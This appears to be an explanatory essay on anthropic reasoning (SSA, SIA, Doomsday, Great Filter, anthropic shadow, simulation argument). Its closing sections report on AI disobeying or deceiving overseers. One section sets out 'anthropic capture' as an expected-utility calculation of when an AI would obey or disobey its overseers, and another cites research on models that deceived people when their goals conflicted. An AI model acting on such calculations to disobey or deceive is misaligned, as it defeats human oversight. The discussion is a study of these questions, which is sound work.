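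SSA has strange implications beyond the Doomsday argument's gloomy forecast. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve as the first two humans, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. To get food without hunting, they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the ordinary chance of a deer is 1 in 10,000, and that without one there will eventually be two billion people. Under SSA, being one of the first two is a billion times likelier if there are never any others, so Adam should expect the deer at odds of 100,000 to one. The same reasoning applies to a deck that Adam has already shuffled. If they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, they can be almost certain that it is.

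Bostrom argues that this is less strange than it looks. Adam's resolution doesn't cause a deer to come, but is a sign that one will, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An outsider who knew the same facts but was not in Adam's reference class would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If a real Adam had tried this, we can say that almost certainly no deer would have come, since we know that many people were born after him. Adam doesn't know that, so he would be rational but mistaken to expect one. Bostrom still found what was left of the result repugnant enough to look for a more general theory than SSA.

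The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, is more comfortable with it. He grants that SIA cancels the Doomsday shift exactly, but considers SIA an ad hoc way to do so. In his view, people find cases like Adam's absurd because they confuse two kinds of probability. Adam's plans don't affect the physical chance of a deer appearing, but they do affect his credence that one will, because that credence reflects his ignorance about where he stands in history.

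Matthew Adelstein replies in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) that the credence itself is unreasonable. A credence about a past event can reasonably depend on what the event would have led to, because we can observe those consequences now. A future event has not yet left any evidence, so its consequences should not affect how likely we think it is. Lewis's answer to Sleeping Beauty has the same problem on a smaller scale, since on Monday his Beauty favours heads only because tails would lead to another waking.

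Adelstein also argues that every rule except SIA has such results. Suppose Adam doesn't yet know which human he is, and thinks it equally likely that there will be one human in total or 10 billion. If he rejects SIA, he is no likelier to exist in the larger population than in the smaller one, so learning that he is the first human would be powerful evidence that he will have no descendants. God then tells him that he is the first, and that he will have billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million, but being first favours having no descendants by ten billion to one, so Adam should conclude that the odds are about 9,500 to one in favour of twenty heads.

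Adam cannot consistently treat the two populations as equally likely both before and after he hears the voice, though some philosophers would let him. Learning that he was not the first would have made him certain of the large population, so the rules of probability require that learning he is the first lower his credence in it. To end up at even odds after hearing that he is first, he must have favoured the large population beforehand by exactly the ratio of the two totals, as SIA prescribes.

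Ćirković later suggested that Adam should doubt that the set-up will ever come about, rather than expect the deer. Adelstein answers with a more modest case. A device will destroy an otherwise safe world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and a follower of SSA in that world's early days should still expect a 47. This seems right, and replies about exotic set-ups don't apply to it. But SIA also leads to strange confidence. If a poker game a century ago would have made the universe vastly more populous only if many royal flushes were dealt, followers of SIA should be confident that they were dealt. Adelstein accepts this because our existence would then be evidence about the game.

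### Using everything you know

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) also avoids the Doomsday argument, so SIA is not the only escape. Neal (2006) presents this rule, which doesn't involve random draws, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Under FNC, you update on the fact that someone exists with all of your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but ignore the fact that this person is you.

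Your memories include your approximate birth rank. Only the 60-billionth human could have those memories, and the chance that this person has them is tiny but doesn't depend on how many people come later. The evidence therefore rules out totals below 60 billion and leaves the relative odds of the other totals unchanged. FNC usually gives the same answers as SIA, because a larger population offers more chances for someone with your memories to exist. The two give different answers when the universe is so large that such a person almost certainly exists, because under FNC extra people then no longer make a theory more likely.

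Neal thinks the Doomsday argument would be absurd even if nobody could say what was wrong with it. Suppose you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people, and visitors tell you that it is the highest in the world. You don't know whether the world holds a few million people or a few billion. By Doomsday reasoning, your "altitude rank" of about 100 favours a world of a few million by a thousand to one. The choice of reference class can also reverse the forecast. Suppose we count intellectual communities instead of people. There were many in the past and there is one now. A collapse would produce many more, while a civilisation that colonised the galaxy would probably remain a single community, so the argument favours colonisation.

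Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, take up an alternative that Neal had mentioned and put aside, called full indexical conditioning. They ask how probable it is that a person, Alice, exists with all her memories *and* that she is the one selected from everyone in the reference class. If Alice's birth rank is *k*, the total number of humans is *N*, and *ε* is the small chance that the person at rank *k* has the rest of her memories, the probability is

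*ε* × 1/*N* if *N* is at least *k*, and 0 otherwise.

FNC has only the *ε*, without the extra factor of 1/*N* that restores the Doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues accept the odd inferences that follow from this factor. For example, with no other information, someone born in Monaco should think it 75 per cent likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues point out that ordinary statistics also misleads anyone who draws an unusual sample, and that in practice people have plenty of other information.

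They want the extra factor because of what FNC implies about life elsewhere. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She doesn't know how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet, so she spreads her credence evenly over the powers of ten, from some tiny chance up to certainty. Under FNC, she multiplies her credence in each value by the value itself, since more life means more chances for Alice to exist. She ends up 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. With the extra factor included, the number of observers cancels out. Alice learns only that the universe probably had to produce at least one observer, which rules out very little.

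This is another form of the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, and Neal doesn't entirely reject the philosopher's reasoning. He argues that favoring the theory with denser life may be justified when two theories agree on the size of the universe, but that no clear conclusion follows when they disagree. He also points out that nobody is in Alice's position, because we can look at the sky.

Keeping the 1/*N* factor brings back the reference class problem, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is only apparent. If Alice counts herself among *Homo sapiens*, the factor is 1 over the number of *Homo sapiens*. If she counts herself among the whole genus *Homo*, it is 1 over the number in the genus, which equals the first factor multiplied by the share of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*. In their view, using the wider class makes the same evidence bear on an additional unknown, that share,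 and the conclusions still agree provided that the class is large enough for the question.

This doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose Alice knows that a billion billion observers of other species exist, whatever happens to humanity. If her reference class is humans, her credence in the smaller human total rises from 5 to 98 per cent. If it is all observers, the two possible totals of observers differ by about one part in 5,000, so her credence stays at 5 per cent. Both classes include every human, so both seem large enough for a question about how many humans there will be. Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes, which would have to deal with this case, to later work.

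Armstrong avoids choosing among these rules by asking what an agent would do. Suppose an event X would ensure humanity's survival, with Ω people in all. Without X, the total will be a smaller number, ω. Another event, Y, has the same probability *p* as X but no connection with survival. The agent may have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. If she cares about average welfare, a pound is worth less to her in a larger population, so the values are:

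- coupon on X: *p*/Ω
- coupon on Y: *p* × [*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω]

The coupon on Y is always worth more. With *p* at one half and totals of 200 trillion and 200 billion, it is worth about 500 times as much. She thinks X and Y equally likely and only prefers to win her pound when there are fewer people to average it over, though an onlooker might conclude that she expects doom. Someone who cared about total welfare would be indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom comes from valuing averages.

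### A filter ahead of us

SIA is reassuring as a reply to the Doomsday argument, but it becomes worrying once we take into account that astronomers have seen no sign of civilisations elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson used SIA to reject the Doomsday argument in 1998. He had also named the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter ends up as a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter could lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves. Even a small part of it ahead of us would be serious. If the whole filter lets through one case in 10^20, a tenth of it on a logarithmic scale lets through only one in a hundred. Hanson's *Beware future filters* relies on this sort of calculation.

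Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favours a filter ahead of us. Hanson's post *Very Bad News* explains the argument with three equally likely worlds, each with three planets, only one of which gets past the filter.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach our stage |
|---|---|
| Before life begins | 1 |
| Between life and intelligence | 1 |
| Between intelligence and space colonisation | 3 |

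We know that our planet has reached this stage. Three of the five planets that have done so are in the world with the late filter, so SIA raises the probability of a late filter from 1/3 to 3/5. The shift is much larger with more planets. If there are a million planets, one of which will colonise space, and we compare only a filter before life with a filter after our stage, SIA favours the late filter by a million to one. In that world, our chance of passing the filter is one in a million. Hanson drastically raised his estimate of the risk of extinction and became far keener on building refuges.

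SIA cancels the first Doomsday argument because every world has the same number of people with your birth rank. But the number of civilisations at our stage varies between worlds, as Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, so SIA favours worlds with a late filter, where more civilisations reach our stage. Switching to SSA doesn't avoid this conclusion. If the one successful civilisation eventually has vastly more people than all the young ones combined, a late filter makes the share of observers at our stage about a million times as large. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace concludes that SIA, SSA and FNC all favour larger filters ahead than we would otherwise expect.

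The case for a late filter depends much more on SIA than on the silent sky. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins covers more than 200 orders of magnitude. An early filter could easily explain an empty sky, so the emptiness alone is weak evidence for a late one. SIA strengthens the case by making early filters much less probable.

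Adelstein accepts that SIA favours late filters but doesn't count this against the rule, because it doesn't give anyone the kind of confidence Adam has about deer. He adds that SIA also favours an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many people at our stage wherever the filter lay. That would remove the comparison Grace relies on, but it would bring in SIA's problems with infinity. Another reply appeals to simulated observers. *SIA won't doom you*, a LessWrong post by an early supporter of Grace's argument, objects that an empty sky suggests a filter only if others have had long enough to fill it.

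In 2021 the physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord included time and distance in a model of civilisations that expand between galaxies. They asked how a survey of the sky should change the estimates of someone who follows SIA. Before the survey, SIA lowers both the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours survives to expand and the estimate of how fast it could travel. Finding nothing can partly reverse this. We would see slow expanders long before they arrived but fast ones only shortly before, so an empty sky counts against slow travel. Such a survey therefore tests the forecasts people make with SIA more than it tests SIA itself.

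### Why humanity looks early

In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors published an explanation of the empty sky that does not require a future disaster. It builds on Carter's idea that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, so the chance of completing *n* in order is roughly proportional to *t* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

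This makes it puzzling that we appeared so early. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total, but many smaller stars will last for trillions. If their planets stay habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear on them in the distant future. Hanson's group calculated that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless reaching that stage takes fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

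They explain our early arrival by a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent anyone new from evolving there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody else can appear, so everyone who appears does so early. Of the model's three parameters, the group took the number of hard steps from Earth's history, set how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when they arise, and inferred a high expansion speed because we see none coming. On these figures, grabby civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

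Assuming that our date is typical is itself anthropic reasoning. Tristan Cook examined other anthropic rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. In one of Cook's example worlds, light from a grabby civilisation reaches Earth in about 1.5 billion years, with a one in 20 million chance of arriving within a century. Under SIA, Cook is highly confident of a future like this. Under SSA, with everyone in an intelligent civilisation as the reference class, Cook gives more credence to humanity being alone, although worlds with grabby civilisations also fit the evidence well. The same model and the same evidence therefore give opposite forecasts, so any predicted date for meeting aliens depends on a choice between SIA and SSA.

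In *Science Advances* in 2025, Daniel Mills and co-authors proposed that there may have been no hard steps. A step that seems to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells, may not have been improbable, though biologists often infer that it was. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have occupied the available niche and shut out later ones. Humans may have appeared when they did because the atmosphere and oceans had only recently become suitable, with enough oxygen for large, active animals. Geologists and biologists can investigate this alternative, but Mills and colleagues have not shown that every step was easy.

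If they are right, the power law no longer applies, and the calculation that makes humanity look early loses its basis. There would then be much less need for a deadline set by grabby aliens to explain why we are early. The empty sky would be harder to explain, because without hard steps in evolution there are fewer candidates for a filter in our past.

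## Extinction risk, the difficulty of AI and simulated minds

Geologists estimate how often natural disasters happen from the traces they leave, such as craters and volcanic ash. Only a species whose ancestors survived can study that record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the record therefore understates the danger from disasters that could have wiped us out. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the disasters we could not find in our recent past, because we would not be here if they had happened.

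### The anthropic shadow

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the prior chance that the catastrophe happened during some past period, and *Q* the chance that our ancestors would have survived it. We could exist because it didn't happen, which has a probability of 1 − *P*, or because it happened and our ancestors survived, which has a probability of *PQ*. Given that we exist, the chance that it lies in our past is therefore

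*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent, so only one surviving species in eleven would have the catastrophe in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and for events that nobody could survive, they put no confidence in estimates based on history.

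The effect should be largest for hazards that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. It should be smaller for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies, and for asteroids, which they can look for directly.

The most extreme case concerns particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without harm. One feared accident is a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and everything near it. *Q* is zero for such a collapse, so anyone who looked would find an undamaged Earth, however common collapses were. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that Hut and Rees's argument should "provide us no comfort".

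### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. In Thomas's model, a supervolcano erupts before each human generation with chance *P*, and life survives each eruption with a known chance *Q*. Jack belongs to a late generation and learns from the geological record how often eruptions have happened. Thomas says that Jack should believe *P* is close to that frequency, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should believe its chance of landing heads is close to the observed share of heads.

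To see why, suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads, and the dog never barks. Its silence is evidence that there were few heads. But someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal.

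We can check the cancellation with numbers. Let *Q* be 0.1 again, and suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. He wants to compare a true rate of 1/11 with a true rate of 1/2.

| Evidence | Odds in favour of the lower rate |
|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven generations | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 1 to 3.9 |
| Both together | 72 to 1 |

One head in eleven tosses of an ordinary coin also favours a bias of 1/11 over a bias of 1/2 by 72 to 1. The second row is the anthropic shadow. It is real, since survivors of a dangerous world will mostly have seen few eruptions, but it matters much less than the fact that very few worlds with a rate of 1/2 have any survivors after eleven generations. According to Thomas, those who find a bias have neglected the evidence that anyone survived at all. If Jack knew the rate was 1/2, he should expect to find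 eruptions in about one generation in eleven, but it doesn't follow that finding one in eleven should make him believe the rate is 1/2.

Unlike the coin-tosser, Jack would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. Thomas therefore introduces Jill, a Martian who faces no danger from volcanoes and has studied Earth's history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so her existence does not filter her evidence, and she can reason about eruptions as she would about a coin. Jack knows everything she does about Earth. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes.

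Bostrom's fishing net, which lets small fish escape, seems to support the anthropic shadow. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our existence is similarly evidence that eruptions are rare, because we are more likely to exist if they are.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. This survival favours a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall worried that such a figure might mislead, because a species may need a long safe period before its members can study their past. Thomas answers that if we did need such a period, we learned this from biology and history, and having had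 one is still evidence of low risk.

Anyone who defends the anthropic shadow has to deny that survival is evidence of safety, but neither of the two main rules, SSA and SIA, supports that denial in a simple case. Suppose the world has one observer a year and lasts at most two years. The chance that it ends after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and you start with equal credence in each. If you are alive in the second year, both rules lower your credence in the higher risk from 50 to 36 per cent.

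The shadow does return under SSA if three further assumptions hold. There must be so many inhabited planets that some survive whatever the risk, the unknown risk must be the same on all of them, and the reference class must contain only observers who have reached our stage and whose existence depended on their planet's survival. Every member of the class has then survived, whatever the level of risk, so the first row of the table no longer applies. If each planet had its own level of risk, most survivors would live on the safe ones, and survival would again be evidence of safety.

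These assumptions are implausible for volcanoes, which depend on local geology. They suit vacuum collapse better, since the laws of physics would set the same risk everywhere and no Martian could survive to observe it. Thomas would reject the narrow reference class even for vacuum collapse, and holds that people should match their credences to known chances whether or not the outcome affects how many observers exist. The disagreement may make little practical difference. Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to try to avoid the selection effect, and estimated with 95 per cent confidence that the average wait for such a collapse is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's direct method gives at least 4.5 billion.

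### What evolution implies about AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Even if only one inhabited planet in 10^1000 produced intelligence, everyone who wondered about it would still live on a planet that had.

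The assumption also matters to anyone who hopes to create AI by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. A more efficient search might need far less computation, but if intelligence depended on a rare accident, programmers might have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

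Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved doesn't tell us whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. SIA multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis by about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies that many times as many planets with observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, it would barely change the view of someone who accepts SIA. But SIA favours easy evolution only up to a point. If intelligence always appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise as late in their planet's history as ours did, and we would probably see others.

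Followers of SSA have to look for evidence that observers were not bound to find. Echolocation is an example, because human intelligence didn't require it. If the hypotheses that it evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them start out equally likely, finding it on Earth favours the second by a hundred to one. Intelligent animals outside our own ancestry provide the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools, and crows and elephants developed impressive abilities on other branches. Evolution can therefore get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

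Slides by Shulman give three explanations that fit the evidence: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, humans were lucky to get past a hard last step from animal intelligence, or the shared ancestor was lucky to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

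The timing of evolution helps to narrow this down. Hanson compared the hard steps in evolution to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. Suppose five locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from burglars who succeed. Their times for the last three locks will be about the same, so we can't tell from those times how hard each lock was. But the time left over at the end will be about as long as each hard lock took, so we can use it to estimate roughly how many hard locks there were.

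Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets where it evolved would get there as early as ours did, and with many more steps the share would be tiny. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is encouraging for AI because it rules out a long series of lucky accidents in the recent evolution of the brain.

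Carter thought our late arrival suggested that intelligence was rare. Evolution's typical timescale has no obvious reason to match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared earlier. That leaves the longer timescale, on which most planets would run out of time before intelligence evolved. Given this, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) only moderately supports the evolutionary argument, which holds that AI should be feasible because evolution produced intelligence. The argument is now mainly of historical interest, because forecasters can measure AI progress directly.

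### The simulation argument

If computers can support minds, some observers may have no biological evolution of their own. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considers what would follow if technologically mature civilisations could run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people in them. He argues that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
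2. Almost none of those that could run many of them choose to.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the history it imitates, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is

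*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If 1 per cent of civilisations run 1,000 simulations each, *fN* is 10 and the simulated fraction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous, because he calculates that a planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a tiny fraction of a second. If *N* were a billion, most people would be unsimulated only if *f* were below one in a billion, which would require the first or second alternative to be true.

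You need an indifference principle to get from this fraction to a credence about yourself. If you know that 91 per cent of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other evidence about whether you are, your credence that you are simulated should be 91 per cent. Elga and Lewis both relied on a similar principle for Beauty's two tails wakings. The indifference principle is weaker than SSA because it applies only among people who can't tell which of them they are. The Doomsday argument, by contrast, requires you to treat yourself as a random draw from a class that includes people whose situations you know differ from yours.

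The argument still depends on substantial assumptions about minds and technology. If computer programs can't be conscious, or if future civilisations mostly simulate worlds quite unlike ours, there may be few simulated people who could be us. The argument also doesn't establish that we are simulated, since the first two alternatives remain open. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* explains that we can't consistently believe both that our descendants have a good chance of running many ancestor simulations and that we are not in one.

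### Counting simulated observers under SIA

SIA strongly favours the third alternative. A world full of ancestor simulations contains far more observers who might be us, so even a small prior credence in such a world becomes near certainty. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this undermines Grace's conclusion that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us.

Grace's argument counts civilisations at our stage on ordinary planets. In the example with a million planets, one of which colonises space, that count is one if the filter is early and a million if it is late. Suppose the successful civilisation runs a trillion simulations of civilisations at our stage. The total is then a trillion plus one if the filter is early and a trillion plus a million if it is late, so SIA favours the late filter by only 1.000001 to 1, instead of a million to one. SIA would strongly favour both over a filter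 so severe that nobody colonised space, because there would then be nobody to run the simulations.

On this count, SIA favours worlds where enough civilisations succeed to use most of the available resources, and the number that fail makes almost no difference. It also favours worlds where advanced AI is possible, since AI would make large simulated populations easier to produce. Grace argued that SIA should make us doubt that AI could become powerful enough to travel between the stars, because such an AI could overcome the barriers that might otherwise explain why we see no alien civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument probably makes this point irrelevant.

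The reply is less reassuring than it seems. If we assume that we are not simulated, the trillion simulated civilisations no longer count in either total, and SIA again favours a late filter by a million to one. If we are simulated, whoever runs the simulation may stop it before we can colonise anything, since simulating a whole galactic civilisation would take far more resources than simulating an early one. People who care mainly about the long-term future also have a practical reason to focus on the case where we are not simulated, because their choices would affect much more in that case.

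### Anthropic capture

An AI could apply the simulation argument to itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "anthropic capture", in which an AI thinks it may be living in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways that its simulators would reward. If the AI believes that simulators might be testing it and would reward it for obeying people, it may obey even if no simulators exist and it could do as it liked.

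Suppose the AI has a credence *s* that it is simulated. Disobeying would gain it *G* if it is in the real world and would cost it a reward of *R* if it is in a simulation. If it follows ordinary expected utility, it obeys when

*s* × *R* > (1 − *s*) × *G*.

If *s* is 90 per cent, the AI has reason to obey only if the reward is worth more than a ninth of what it could gain by disobeying. An AI with modest goals might get almost everything it wanted from its simulators, so it would have good reason to obey. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with something might gain a billion times more by disobeying in the real world than any simulator could offer, so it would disobey unless it was almost completely certain that it was simulated.

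An AI's credence that it is simulated depends on its anthropic rule. Under SIA, a slight suspicion that vast numbers of simulated AIs are in its position can become near certainty. An AI that uses only the indifference principle first has to decide how likely such simulations are, and may think them very unlikely. An updateless AI that cared only about what happened outside simulations would disobey even if nearly all of its copies were simulated, because rewards inside simulations would be worth nothing to it. The AI must also believe that its simulators reward obedience. Simulators who wanted to see a rebellion might reward that instead, and the AI may find no evidence inside the simulation of which behavior they reward.

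*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) applies a related idea to current language models. It cites research in which advanced models deceived people when their goals conflicted, and proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview based on the simulation hypothesis that developers would design for AI systems. Developers would not have to wait for an AI to work out that it might be simulated, but they would still have to make it believe the worldview rather than just repeat it, and give it goals that its supposed simulators could satisfy.
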